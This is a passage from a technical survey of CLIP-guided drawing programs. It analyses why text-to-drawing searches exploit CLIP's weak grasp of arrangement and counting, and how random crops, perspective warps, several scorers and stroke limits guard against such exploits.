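A toy model shows why a picture of only one of the two things in a prompt can score well. Suppose the prompt's vector is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "dog" and one for "parrot". If a picture shows only a dog, its vector points along the "dog" vector and it scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. A picture that shows both animals equally well scores 1 wherever the parrot is, because the sum doesn't encode position. Real CLIP vectors are not simple sums, and real scores are much lower.

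Even in this model, leaving out the parrot lowers the score, so a good search should eventually add it. Fernando and colleagues' tournament may have made that harder, because it never combines a good dog in one candidate with a good parrot in another. One candidate's descendants have to replace the other's and then evolve the missing animal from scratch. A dog without a parrot could therefore result from a failed search rather than an exploit.

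*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) tests whether scorers detect a single incorrect detail added to a description, such as "with a parrot sitting next to it" for a picture of a lone dog. The best of sixteen models was right 76.4 per cent of the time on descriptions of COCO photographs.

### Two readings at once

The same arithmetic can favour unrequested objects, such as the joggers among the hamburgers in CLIPDraw's "Fast Food". If CLIP treats "fast" and "food" partly as separate words, a drawing of a meal with a race behind it could match the prompt better than a drawing of the meal alone.

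In "a painting of a starry night sky", the word "painting" can describe the style of the picture or name an object in it. CLIPDraw's drawing, which includes a painter at a canvas, used both meanings. A person would normally settle on one, but the CLIP score doesn't require that, and a picture that covers both may be more likely to score well.

### Testing CLIP on arrangement

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested on a large scale whether CLIP is sensitive to arrangement. A bag of words is a list of the words in a text without their order, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" have the same bag of words.

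Their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has three kinds of test:

- For relations, the model sees a photograph and chooses between a true caption and one with the two objects swapped, as in the horse and the grass. There are 23,937 cases covering 48 relations.
- For attributes, the false caption exchanges the descriptions, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". There are 28,748 cases.
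- For word order, the model has to find the original caption among four rearrangements of its words.

In the first two tests, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used only objects at least a quarter as wide and a quarter as tall as the photograph. They then cropped the photograph closely around the pair, so both objects were clearly visible in the images given to CLIP.

They also made a variant called NegCLIP by training a finished CLIP model further on COCO photographs, adding captions with swapped words and photographs that were hard to tell apart. The table compares CLIP and NegCLIP on the attribute test, a selection of relations and one of the word-order tests.

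| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| "wearing" | 50% | 47% | 99% |
| "on" | 50% | 52% | 86% |
| "behind" | 50% | 56% | 29% |
| "to the left of" | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| "to the right of" | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Original COCO caption among five | 20% | 46% | 86% |

CLIP was right about 60 per cent of the time, averaged over all relations with rare ones given the same weight as common ones. It did no better than guessing on left and right, which together make up 65 per cent of the cases.

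NegCLIP's gains look less impressive when broken down by relation. "The shirt is wearing the man" is implausible even without an image, so a model can improve on "wearing" just by learning which sentences make sense. Swapping the objects in a left-right caption usually leaves a sensible sentence, and the extra training didn't help with those captions. On "behind", it lowered the model's accuracy to well below chance.

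CLIP scored 46 per cent on the word-order test, more than twice what guessing would give, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that the models they tested have little or no preference for correctly formed sentences. CLIP distinguishes many scrambled sentences from correct ones, but it often fails to detect an exchange of roles when the sentence remains grammatical.

This helps assess a claim by Fernando and colleagues that their scorer "understands the grammar of sentences to some extent". One of them ran the prompt "Jungle in the Tiger" sixteen times and found the pictures more varied than those for "Tiger in the Jungle". But a scorer can lead the search to different pictures by giving the two phrases different vectors, without matching either phrase to the right arrangement. Scoring both sets of pictures against both phrases would be a better test. Fernando and colleagues' usual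 scorer was not CLIP, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues' figures may not apply to it exactly.

CLIP's training does little to teach it arrangement. A batch of captions from the web rarely includes a wrong caption with the same words as the right one in a different order, so CLIP can usually find the right caption by identifying the things in the picture. Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked this by shuffling all the words in COCO's captions. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50 per cent of 5,000 photographs with the original captions and for 34 per cent with the shuffled ones. They call the loss marginal for most models. CLIP's 16-point drop is more than marginal, but a model that relied heavily on word order would have lost far more.

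### Information that the score doesn't use

A low score on these tests could mean that CLIP's vectors lack the information, or that the comparison between them doesn't use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, separated the two possibilities for attributes. On computer-made scenes of simple coloured shapes, CLIP scored the correct caption above one with swapped colours only 56 per cent of the time. On two sets of animal scenes, the figures were 51 and 50 per cent.

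They then trained simple classifiers to predict an object's colour from a single vector. For the coloured shapes, the classifiers were 96 per cent accurate on picture vectors and 100 per cent accurate on text vectors, compared with 12 per cent for guessing among eight colours. Either kind of vector alone was therefore enough to recover the colours of particular objects.

Those accuracies somewhat overstate how well CLIP's vectors link attributes to objects. Koishigarina and colleagues trained control encoders to recognize which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Classifiers still reached 66 per cent on the control's picture vectors and 85 per cent on its text vectors. CLIP did better than the control on both, but by only 15 points on text.

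Their repair is to multiply the text vector by a learned matrix A before comparing it with the picture, so that the score becomes

score = (p · At) / (|p| × |At|)

Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix A on captions with swapped attributes, and it improved matching on ARO and other tests. A drawing program could use A with little extra computation, since it would multiply the prompt's vector by A only once per run. But they tested A only on matching, not in a search that might exploit its errors.

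Spatial relations look harder to repair. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests how well a classifier can identify a changed word in a caption from CLIP's text vector, compared with a classifier that gets only the word counts. For colours, the classifier using CLIP's vector kept 94 per cent of the other's accuracy above chance, but for spatial relations it kept only 19 per cent. When the text was only the changed sentence, the figures were 98 and 52 per cent. When two captions had the same words and differed only in which object was where, a classifier told them apart 57 per cent of the time.

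Much of the information about spatial relations is therefore already missing from the text vector. A drawing program uses the prompt only through that vector, so neither a better search nor a new matrix can fully restore what the encoder lost. This is consistent with the difficulty Frans and colleagues had in getting CLIPDraw to move a sailboat to the other side of the picture.

Comparing smaller pieces of picture and text is not enough by itself. *BindCLIP* (2026) examines scores that match each word to image patches and combine the results. Two words can match the same patch without penalty, so such a score "measures presence and not assignment". In the paper's tests, these simple combinations did worse than ordinary CLIP.

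Newer scorers still have the problem. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how well models handle the parts of a description separately and together. On the most complex scenes in one of its tests, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 35 per cent with separate parts to 18 per cent with the combination, and SigLIP 2's fell from 25 to 9 per cent.

Retraining and new scoring rules help more on some tests than on others. The model in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) gains 14.4 per cent over CLIP on ARO's relation tests but only 5.8 per cent on its attribute tests. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) reports an ARO average of 85.94 per cent, but its method scores lower than a rival on word order and on captions with swapped objects. These benchmarks test choosing between captions, and a search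 for drawings that score well would test the new scores much harder.

### Do random crops reward copies?

CLIP is weak at judging arrangement, which explains why a misplaced object barely lowers the score. It is also weak at counting, as OpenAI noted when it released the model, so extra sailboats may barely lower the score either. Neither weakness explains why the program would add them, but the crops might.

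Suppose that each of CLIPDraw's random crops has a 0.5 chance of catching a given sailboat, and that it scores 0.35 if it contains at least one and 0.20 if it contains none. With k sailboats, the average score is

average = 0.35 − 0.15 × 0.5ᵏ

| Sailboats | Chance that a crop contains one | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.341 |

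These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They are based on the assumptions that every crop contains either a whole sailboat or none of it, that a crop's chance of containing one boat is independent of its chance of containing another, and that CLIP gives the same score to one boat and to several. The calculation also treats the boats as equally recognizable when the program draws each one with fewer strokes.

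How independent the boats are depends on their positions. Two boats side by side usually fall inside the same crops, so the second adds little. Boats on opposite sides of the canvas can do better than the figures in the table, because a crop that misses one is more likely to include the other.

A single large sailboat can score slightly higher than three small ones. If it leaves a recognizable part in 90 per cent of crops, and a part scores as well as the whole, the average is 0.335. Crops therefore reward spreading the subject over the canvas, for example by enlarging it or repeating it.

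Random starting strokes may make repeated objects more likely, even without crops. Gradient descent improves the strokes where they are, so several parts of the canvas could begin to look like sails at the same time. Small adjustments cannot easily merge two half-finished boats, and erasing one might lower the score.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter. *VQGAN-CLIP* also averages its score over several crops, but Frans and colleagues found that searching VQGAN's inputs tended to give a single object. Crops alone therefore don't force repetition, though the generator's training on ordinary images may have suppressed it. Frans and colleagues also tried different distortions in CLIPDraw and saw no noticeable effect on the drawings, but they don't report checking for repeated objects. The drawings they made without any distortions were unrecognizable, so they don't provide evidence either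 way.

No one seems to have published a direct test of the crop explanation. One test would be to run CLIPDraw from the same starting strokes with two sets of distortions, one that includes crops and one that always keeps the whole canvas in view, and have people count the objects in the drawings. Another would be to erase all but one sailboat from a finished drawing and score it again. If the average score over crops fell while the score for the whole canvas stayed the same, the extra boats would be there because they raise the crops' scores.

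### Symbols for abstract prompts

For some abstract prompts, CLIPDraw drew things that people associate with the words. It drew smiling faces and fireworks for "Happiness", a figure like a monk for "Enlightenment", and an infinity symbol under a sky full of galaxies for "The space between infinity". An illustrator might handle these prompts the same way, so it makes little sense to call the drawings exploits unless the user wanted something else.

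The drawing for "Self" shows one body with several heads. Frans and colleagues suggest that it evokes a person with several outward personalities. But CLIPDraw often repeats its subject, so the extra heads may have the same cause as the extra sailboats. Running the prompt many times, and comparing the drawings with those for plain prompts such as "a head" or "a person", would show whether the heads have anything to do with the word "self".

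Associations also carry biases. Fernando and colleagues report, without giving counts, that most of the pictures their program made for "self-portrait" were of white men, and that prompts for a nurse or a doctor tended to reproduce the biases in web pictures of those professions. The prompt "self-portrait" leaves the sitter's sex and race open, so the search can settle on whichever face scores best, which probably depends on the faces that most often accompany the phrase in the training data.

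Frans and colleagues warn that CLIPDraw's symbols do not necessarily reflect human culture and may be artefacts of CLIP's training data. A bias becomes visible only across many runs. A user who sees a single drawing can easily miss it, since a portrait of a white man is a fair depiction of "self-portrait".

Naming the missing group in the prompt may not be enough to correct the omission. Fernando and colleagues expect rarer subjects, such as "black virgin and child", to be harder to score and to give worse pictures on average. Designers may then drop those subjects. Fernando and colleagues have not measured these effects.

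### A separate prompt for each region

If the text vector contains little information about where things belong, the user can supply the layout separately. Mirowski and colleagues divide a collage into nine overlapping regions, arranged three by three, and score each against its own prompt. They also score a reduced copy of the whole collage against an overall prompt. For a landscape, the prompts for the top row might be "sky with sun", "sky" and "sky with moon", with "trees" further down.

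The sun goes on the left because only the left region's prompt includes the word "sun". CLIP just needs to recognize a sun in the picture it receives, which it does much better than interpreting the word "left".

The regions also allow a larger canvas, 448 by 448 pixels instead of CLIP's usual 224 by 224. Evenly spaced regions of 224 by 224 pixels overlap their neighbours by half, so the middle quarter of the canvas belongs to four regions and each corner to only one. The overlap should help objects continue smoothly from one region to the next, but it makes the layout less exact, because a sun near the inner edge of the left region is also inside the middle one.

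Mirowski and colleagues combine the ten losses, the quantities the program minimizes, with either an ordinary average or a harmonic mean. Suppose nine parts score 0.30 and the region for the trees scores only 0.10. The ordinary average of the scores is 0.28, so the missing trees reduce it only slightly. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, is 0.25. If each loss is the score with a minus sign, improving the weakest region therefore lowers the combined loss more with the harmonic mean than with the ordinary average.

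This remedy works only if the regions have different prompts. If all nine had the prompt "a sailboat", the program would again score higher by repeating the boat. Four small sailboats, placed where regions overlap, would be enough to put one in every region.

Mirowski and colleagues show finished collages but no comparison with a single prompt, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The closest measurements come from tests of matching captions with pictures. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares overlapping crops of an image with separate segments of its caption, without retraining CLIP. This raised accuracy from 12.8 to 84.9 per cent in a test of choosing between captions that differed in colour, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

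Accuracy rose much less for materials, from 8.8 to 32.9 per cent, and for sizes, from 2.8 to 20.0 per cent, and it fell for quantities, from 11.9 to 8.6 per cent. This pattern makes sense because a crop around one object removes the other object's colour, which could cause confusion. But the crop may also remove the object needed to judge relative size, and it can't show how many objects are in the whole picture.

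Regional prompts should therefore work best for layouts the user can describe piece by piece, such as a sun on one side and a moon on the other. They are less suited to "a dog chasing a cat", where the relation crosses the boundary between regions. The tenth score covers the whole picture, but it depends on the same CLIP vectors, which represent such relations poorly. The user also has to decide where everything goes, which may be an advantage for an artist planning a collage.

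## Random crops, perspective warps and noise as guards

Most of the drawing programs described so far score randomly distorted copies of a picture instead of the picture itself. Each copy is cropped, tilted or recoloured a little differently, and the program tries to raise the average score. This favours good drawings, because a cat still looks like a cat when it is tilted or its edges are trimmed, while a pattern that merely happens to score well with CLIP will often lose its high score.

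### The averaged score

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, write the averaged score of a picture I as

S(I) = E[score(T(I), prompt)]

where T is a distortion drawn at random and E is the expected value, the average over every distortion the program might draw. There are too many to try, so in practice a program draws D of them and uses

S(I) ≈ (1/D) × [score(T₁(I), prompt) + … + score(T_D(I), prompt)]

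CLIPDraw sums the scores without dividing by D. The sum is always D times the average, so the same picture is best under both.

With random crops, exact pixel positions stop mattering. Suppose the program cuts out a square with sides 90 per cent as long as the canvas, then enlarges it to CLIP's usual 224 pixels. A mark at horizontal position 150 can land anywhere from about 142 to 167, depending on where the cut falls. Most versions of CLIP first divide a picture into a grid of square patches, so the mark may fall in a different patch each time. Enlarging also blends neighbouring pixels, which blurs patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next.

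Suppose a pattern of faint dots adds 0.10 to the score when it lines up with CLIP's grid and nothing otherwise. If it lines up in one distorted copy out of fifty, it adds only 0.002 to the average. A better-drawn roof that adds 0.02 in four copies out of five adds 0.016, eight times as much. Averaging has the same effect in gradient descent, because the program works backwards through each distortion to the original shapes. If moving an edge helps in one copy and does equal harm in another, the two slopes cancel.

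Liu and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two examples. In the first, they changed each pixel of a photograph in one small step, in whichever direction raised its CLIP score. The ordinary score rose a lot although the photograph looked the same, while the averaged score resisted the attack. In the second, they started from a dog made by the image generator BigGAN and searched for "A photo of a cat". Searching with the ordinary score raised that score but changed little except the dog's colour. Searching with the averaged score soon produced a white cat and raised the ordinary score by a similar amount. The first example is a fairly gentle test, since the attack takes a single step and a drawing program takes hundreds.

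Researchers who study adversarial images call this average "expectation over transformation." Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2017 for the opposite purpose, to make objects that would still be misclassified when photographed from different angles. They optimized the average over many simulated views. One result was a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most viewpoints.

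The turtle complicates the case for using the average as a guard. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging helps because an exploit has to fool CLIP on most of the copies at once, which is much harder than fooling it on one. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) gives the same reason for using perspective warps when editing photographs. It is harder, but maximizing the average is also the standard way to make exploits that survive distortion.

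### How the programs distort their pictures

CLIPDraw warps each copy and then crops it. The warp shifts the picture's four corners by random amounts, as if someone were looking at the paper from an angle. It moves the point (x, y) to

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The four corners have eight coordinates, enough to determine the eight numbers a to h. Straight lines stay straight, but parallel lines can converge. If g and h are both zero, the denominators become 1 and the warp can only shift, stretch, rotate, mirror or slant the picture. CLIPDraw then cuts out a random part of the warped picture and enlarges it. It makes eight new copies this way in every round.

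Mathur and colleagues use the same two functions with four copies per round. Their program runs for 1,000 rounds, compared with 250 for CLIPDraw, so it still scores twice as many copies in total. *StyleCLIPDraw* (2022), which adds a sample picture to set the drawing's style, also uses the crops and warps. The paper's reason is that the search can exploit minor flaws in CLIP.

In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, Fernando and colleagues apply a random projective transformation (a perspective warp) each time they score a picture. They adopted this after the "scream" run and the misleading pixel images. They don't describe averaging over several copies.

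Tian and Ha average over random crops, and their random-noise background probably also acts as a guard. If each background pixel takes a random brightness between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is 0.29. One black triangle at the maximum opacity of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.45 and the standard deviation to 0.26. In a single pixel, the change of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from the noise. Over a block of 20 by 20 pixels, the standard deviation of the average brightness is only 0.013, so the triangle stands out. The noise therefore favours large shapes over fine detail.

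*VQGAN-CLIP*, which steers the image generator VQGAN, has the longest list of augmentations. It takes random crops, then applies flips, perspective warps and other geometric changes, colour shifts and noise.

| Source | Distortions | Copies per picture scored |
|---|---|---|
| Frans and colleagues | Perspective warp, then crop and enlarge | 8 |
| Mathur and colleagues | The same | 4 |
| *StyleCLIPDraw* | Crops and perspective warps | Several |
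| Fernando and colleagues | Projective warp | Apparently 1 |
| Tian and Ha | Crops, with a noise background | Several |
| *VQGAN-CLIP* | Crops, flips, geometric warps, colour changes, noise | Many |

Random crops often cut off marks near the edges of the drawing. With the 90 per cent crop from the earlier example, a mark 2 per cent of the way in from the left edge appears in only a fifth of the copies. If it is also 2 per cent from the top, it appears in one copy out of 25. Strokes there have little effect on the score, so the search may leave marks from the random start in place. CLIPDraw should reduce this problem because it warps the image before cropping it, and the warp moves the corners inwards, away from the edges that the crop cuts off.

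### Lucky draws

Random distortions add luck to the score. A drawing of a cat scores higher when the crop happens to centre the face than when it cuts the face in half. If an evolutionary search compares two drawings under different distortions, the worse one can score higher, and the program then overwrites the better one.

Averaging reduces the luck. If the score of a single copy has a standard deviation of σ and the distortions are independent, the average of D copies has a standard deviation of

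σ / √D

Suppose one drawing deserves 0.30 and its rival 0.28, and single copies of either vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores follow a bell curve, the weaker drawing wins this often:

| Copies of each drawing | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that the weaker drawing wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.015 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.011 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.008 | 3% |
| 64 | 0.004 | Less than 0.01% |

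Halving the noise takes four times as many distorted copies. Fernando and colleagues run 100,000 contests between two drawings, so using eight copies of each would mean scoring 1.6 million pictures instead of 200,000. The extra copies might not be worth it, because their program scores both drawings again in every contest, and a drawing that wins by luck soon has to win again with new distortions. Even with a single copy of each, the better drawing in the example wins two contests out of three.

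Giving both drawings the same distortion reduces the effect of luck with less computation. A crop that removes the left third of the canvas will often lower both scores, and the shared loss does not affect the difference between them. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, one shared distortion is as informative about that difference as five separate distortions of each drawing. This would also suit PGPE, which uses the difference between the two scores in each mirrored pair.

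Luck is a bigger problem when a program keeps the best score it has seen. Among 100 equally good drawings, each scored on one distorted copy with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score will be about 0.075 above the drawings' true score. Averaging over eight copies of each drawing still leaves an excess of about 0.027. A fair final score therefore requires scoring the winner again on new random distortions.

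The number of copies has little effect on which picture the search is aiming for. Searches that draw one new distortion per round and those that draw eight optimize the same expected value, but using one gives a noisier estimate of it. *VQGAN-CLIP* explains that it uses many copies because updates based on a single image are erratic and averaging makes them less variable. Fernando and colleagues' single warp can therefore protect against the same exploits as CLIPDraw's eight copies, provided the search runs long enough for the noise to average out.

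### CLIPDraw with the distortions switched off

Frans and colleagues tested the guard by running CLIPDraw with and without it on seven prompts. Each run used 256 strokes and 250 steps, and they repeated each one from ten random starts. They scored every finished drawing on 64 newly distorted copies. The table gives the average scores, with the standard deviation across runs for the two versions of CLIPDraw. The last three columns cover methods that search pixels or the inputs of an image generator.

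| Prompt | CLIPDraw | Without distortions | Pixels | BigGAN | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drawing of a cat | 0.376 ± 0.005 | 0.240 ± 0.015 | 0.385 | 0.325 | 0.377 |
| A painting of a sunset | 0.390 ± 0.004 | 0.325 ± 0.015 | 0.215 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Underwater | 0.413 ± 0.006 | 0.247 ± 0.004 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.358 |
| Sheep wearing a top hat | 0.434 ± 0.010 | 0.215 ± 0.011 | 0.434 | 0.321 | 0.411 |
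| A 3D rendering of a temple | 0.467 ± 0.005 | 0.240 ± 0.009 | 0.385 | 0.311 | 0.430 |
| Watercolour of a firetruck | 0.507 ± 0.007 | 0.233 ± 0.007 | 0.385 | 0.318 | 0.457 |
| Third Eye | 0.436 ± 0.010 | 0.251 ± 0.013 | 0.385 | 0.323 | 0.368 |

Drawings made with distortions scored higher on every prompt, by 0.18 on average. The gap was smallest for the sunset (0.065) and largest for the firetruck (0.274). The results varied so little between runs that chance can't explain the gaps. The sunset may have had the smallest gap because its broad bands of colour survive most crops, even in a drawing made without crops.

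The test is partly circular, since only one version of the program used distortions of this kind while making its drawings. That version would probably have scored better even if all the drawings had been nonsense. Blurring the drawings, or printing and photographing them, would have been a fairer test.

Frans and colleagues say the unguarded drawings scored high on the undistorted canvas but don't give the scores, so the size of the drop is unknown. They also don't give a score for the random starting strokes, so one can't tell whether 0.240 for the cat means the search achieved a little or nothing.

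Frans and colleagues judged that drawings made without guards look like nonsense. Their judgment is believable because the contrast they describe is so stark, but they collected no ratings from other people and knew which version had made each drawing.

The pixel column probably contains a copying error, so the rest of the table should be read with some caution. BigGAN and VQGAN also have the same mean and standard deviation for the sunset. The column for CLIPDraw without distortions has no such repeats, so the main comparison may well be sound, but it is not reliable to the third decimal place.

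In a blog post, *CLIPDraw: Exploring Text to Drawing Synthesis*, Frans informally compares CLIPDraw with VectorAscent, an earlier project by Ajay Jain that combined CLIP with the same renderer. He writes that the key difference is the distortions, which seem to make the drawings look more consistent.

### Does the choice of distortion matter?

Frans and colleagues became more confident in their choice of distortions between two versions of their paper. In the 2021 preprint, they wrote that a more robust set might exist and left the question to future research. In the 2022 conference paper, they reported that trials with different distortions showed no noticeable influence on the drawings. They refer to an appendix for those trials, and the main text doesn't list the distortions they tried or give any scores.

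The best evidence against the claim comes from 3D models. Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, filled a block of space with small cells, each with its own density and colour. Their program photographed the block with virtual cameras, scored the photographs with CLIP and adjusted the cells by gradient descent. They switched three groups of distortions on and off:

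- With none of them, the results were noisy and did not match the prompt.
- Colour changes, shifts and blanked-out rectangles produced textures, but scattered them through space like a cloud of dots.
- Random backgrounds, such as checkerboards and noise, produced a compact object that looked more like a single thing.
- Colour changes, shifts, blanked-out rectangles and random backgrounds together matched the prompts more clearly.
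- Adding perspective warps removed unwanted background texture from an apple tree, but made a plate of food too smooth, almost like a cartoon.

Lee and Chang found that images for many prompts looked better without perspective warps, but they kept the warps in most later experiments, only because tuning the settings for each prompt was impractical. Perspective warping is one of the two distortions CLIPDraw uses, so its effect on drawings is worth testing properly.

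These findings are also judgements by eye, based on a handful of prompts. The disagreement may arise because a block of cells restricts the picture much less than a set of strokes does. When Lee and Chang used a small neural network to produce the cells' values, instead of adjusting each cell directly, the backgrounds were clean even without perspective warps. A more restrictive encoding seems to reduce the need for distortions. Strokes may restrict the picture enough that one reasonable set of distortions works about as well as another, though the unguarded CLIPDraw drawings show that strokes alone are not enough.

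Distortions can also stop a search from getting started. In Lee and Chang's tests, using distortions without a separate reward for a compact object left the block completely empty. They suggest that distortions make the score change more abruptly, so the search finds no useful direction. Liu and colleagues claim the opposite, that averaging makes the score smoother.

Lee and Chang's measurements fit Liu and colleagues' account better, because the gradients were close to zero, meaning the score was nearly flat. In an almost empty scene, a faint mark that raises the score on one view may do nothing on the next, so averaging over views removes most of the gradient. CLIPDraw avoids this by starting with hundreds of visible strokes, some of which already raise the average score slightly.

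*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) still used random distortions in a test that optimized images to match a text. Each of the 1,000 rounds used 32 copies of the image with random colour changes, shifts and blanked-out areas. Ordinary CLIP produced images that people could interpret. Versions of CLIP trained to resist misleading changes produced better images with much less fine-grained noise, so the distortions had not removed all the noise that a better scorer could.

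The same paper leaves distortions out of its main experiments because they hide what the scorer responds to by itself. This is reasonable because a researcher may learn more about a scorer's weaknesses without the guard, but someone who wants a good drawing should use it.

Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, measured how far nine distortions, including noise, blur, flips and perspective warps, move CLIP's picture vectors. For a drawing program, it would be useful to compare how far each distortion moves the vectors of ordinary pictures and known exploits. The best guard hardly changes the vector of a fair depiction but greatly changes that of an exploit. A distortion that moves both equally lowers all the scores without helping the search choose between them.

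### Exploits that survive

Using a distortion means treating some property of the picture as irrelevant to the prompt. Crops change the exact framing, flips swap left and right, and colour changes alter the exact shade. None of them disrupts an exploit that doesn't depend on these properties.

Writing and repeated objects survive warps and crops, and crops may even encourage repetition. Large areas of a suggestive colour also survive, unless the colour changes are strong.

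Flips should weaken writing somewhat, because they turn "Yeti" into mirror writing in half the copies. Suppose a word adds 0.03 to the score when it reads normally, about the average that Lin and colleagues measured on web images, and nothing when mirrored. With flips it still adds 0.015 on average, so writing it still raises the score. Flips don't affect words such as "TOOT", which read the same in a mirror. CLIPDraw doesn't use flips. They would also spoil any prompt that depends on left and right or asks for lettering.

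Distortions can penalize an accurate drawing. *VQGAN-CLIP* warns that a random crop can drastically change what a picture shows. A crop of "Sheep wearing a top hat" may contain only the sheep, but the program still adjusts the image to make that crop match the whole prompt. It could move the hat closer to the centre, which is harmless, or add a second hat lower down. Strong colour changes would similarly lower the score of a drawing of "a blue dog" that uses the right blue.

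Liu and colleagues argue that distorting a picture doesn't damage its match with the prompt, because CLIP was trained on pictures with varied colours, views and positions. This holds for mild distortions of ordinary scenes. It is less convincing for prompts about colour, position or number, where a distortion can change whether the picture fits the prompt.

A recent program varies the wording as well as the picture. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses crops with sides of 85 and 95 per cent, random rescaling, flips and colour changes, and places the prompt in phrases such as "photo of" and "a high quality image of". This looks like a second guard, but it works quite differently. If t₁ to t_K are the vectors for K phrasings, scaled to length 1 like the picture's vector p, then

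(1/K) × (p · t₁ + … + p · t_K) = p · t̄

where t̄ is the average of the text vectors. For a score that averages the cosines, many phrasings therefore amount to a single new target. This can remove the quirks of one wording, but it doesn't check the picture from several sides. Distorting the picture does, because each copy goes through CLIP's image encoder separately.

### Several scorers at once

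A program can also use several scorers during the search, as White did with his six classifiers, so that a quirk of one network counts for less. Lee and Chang did the same with two CLIP models, using the combined score

score from the first model + 0.5 × score from the second model

An exploit that raises the first score by 0.10 and leaves the second unchanged gains 0.10. A real improvement that raises both by 0.08 gains 0.12, so the search now prefers the improvement. With the first model alone, the search would have preferred the exploit.

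The largest CLIP model Lee and Chang tried, ViT-L/14, produced very noisy, incoherent objects by itself, despite the distortions. The smaller ViT-B/16 did much better. They suspect that images that fool the larger model are easier to find, possibly because it relies too much on texture. Pairing the larger model with a smaller one gave finer detail than any single model on prompts such as flowers and a bonsai plant.

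Combining two scorers did not always help. The pizza had less detail with two scorers than with a single smaller one. Lee and Chang think the two models scored different pizzas highest, so the search produced something in between.

They also checked the results with a second scorer that the search did not use. They optimized objects for 153 prompts with ViT-B/16 and measured how often a model ranked the right prompt first for an object. They compared two of their own methods with Dream Fields, an earlier program for making 3D objects from text.

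| Method | Scorer used in the search | Different CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields | 93.5% | 59.8% |
| Cells adjusted directly | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| Cells produced by a network | 98.7% | 88.2% |

All three methods used some random distortions, and all three lost accuracy under the second model. Dream Fields lost 34 percentage points, and the other two lost 8 and 10. The distortions evidently did not stop the search from fitting features of one particular scorer. Under the scorer it had optimized, Dream Fields did slightly better than the method that adjusted the cells directly, but under the second model it did 23 points worse.

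Adding more scorers helps less and less when they make the same mistakes. If each scorer's error has a variance of 1 and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average error of K scorers has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/K. The variance is 0.75 with two scorers and 0.55 with ten, and it never falls below 0.5. Scorers probably share the flaw of rewarding written words, so writing "Yeti" in the corner of a drawing can raise its score from all of them.

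## Limits on the number of strokes and shapes

A primitive budget limits the number of strokes or shapes, which restricts the pictures a program can make, whereas random distortions change how it scores them. Sixteen strokes can't cover a canvas with fine texture, so a search with so few might have to produce something people recognize. Several groups have drawn the same subject with different budgets, and their pictures become simpler as the budget shrinks, but it is much less certain that exploits become rarer too.

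### The same subject with more shapes

Frans and colleagues gave CLIPDraw the prompt "The Eiffel Tower" with several stroke counts. With 16 strokes, it drew the tower as a few straight lines. With more strokes, the tower gained detail and depth, and background colours and shading appeared. Mirowski and colleagues saw a similar change in collages of a bull made from photographs of tree leaves. The bull went from abstract, in the manner of Picasso, to realistic as the number of leaves increased.

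Tian and Ha tried 10, 25, 50 and 200 triangles. When the program copied an existing picture, adding triangles always brought the copy closer to the original. The effect was less predictable with text prompts. The program worked well with up to 50 triangles, but using 200 improved the drawing for the sentence about Google's headquarters and made the one for "A picture of Tokyo" worse. Tian and Ha suggest that large numbers of overlapping transparent triangles may be hard to combine, and leave the question to later work.

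A larger budget can't lower the best possible score, because the program could make 150 of the 200 triangles transparent and keep its best 50-triangle drawing. The Tokyo drawing therefore has two likely explanations. The search may have failed, since it had to adjust four times as many numbers in the same 2,000 rounds. Or it may have found a picture that scores higher and looks worse, which would be an exploit. Tian and Ha judge the drawing by eye and give no score for it, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right. A longer run might, because it should improve the drawing only if the search failed.

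Mathur and colleagues' program divides the canvas into squares and starts with a few lines, semicircles and circles in each square that seems important for the prompt. They found that using very few shapes produced abstract sketches, while three or four of each type per square gave more detail. Adding more did not necessarily improve the sketches and made the search slower and harder.

Their paper is unclear about how many shapes per square they finally chose. One passage describes three, one of each type, and another describes three of each type, or nine in total. With up to 32 squares in use, the limit is 96 shapes under the first description and 288 under the second.

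### Sketches of photographs

*CLIPasso* (Vinker, Pajouheshgar and colleagues, 2022) sets much lower limits, turning photographs into sketches of 32, 16, 8 or 4 black strokes. It uses no text prompt. It compares the sketch with the photograph using CLIP's final vectors, which mainly reflect the subject, and two of CLIP's intermediate layers, which also reflect pose and layout.

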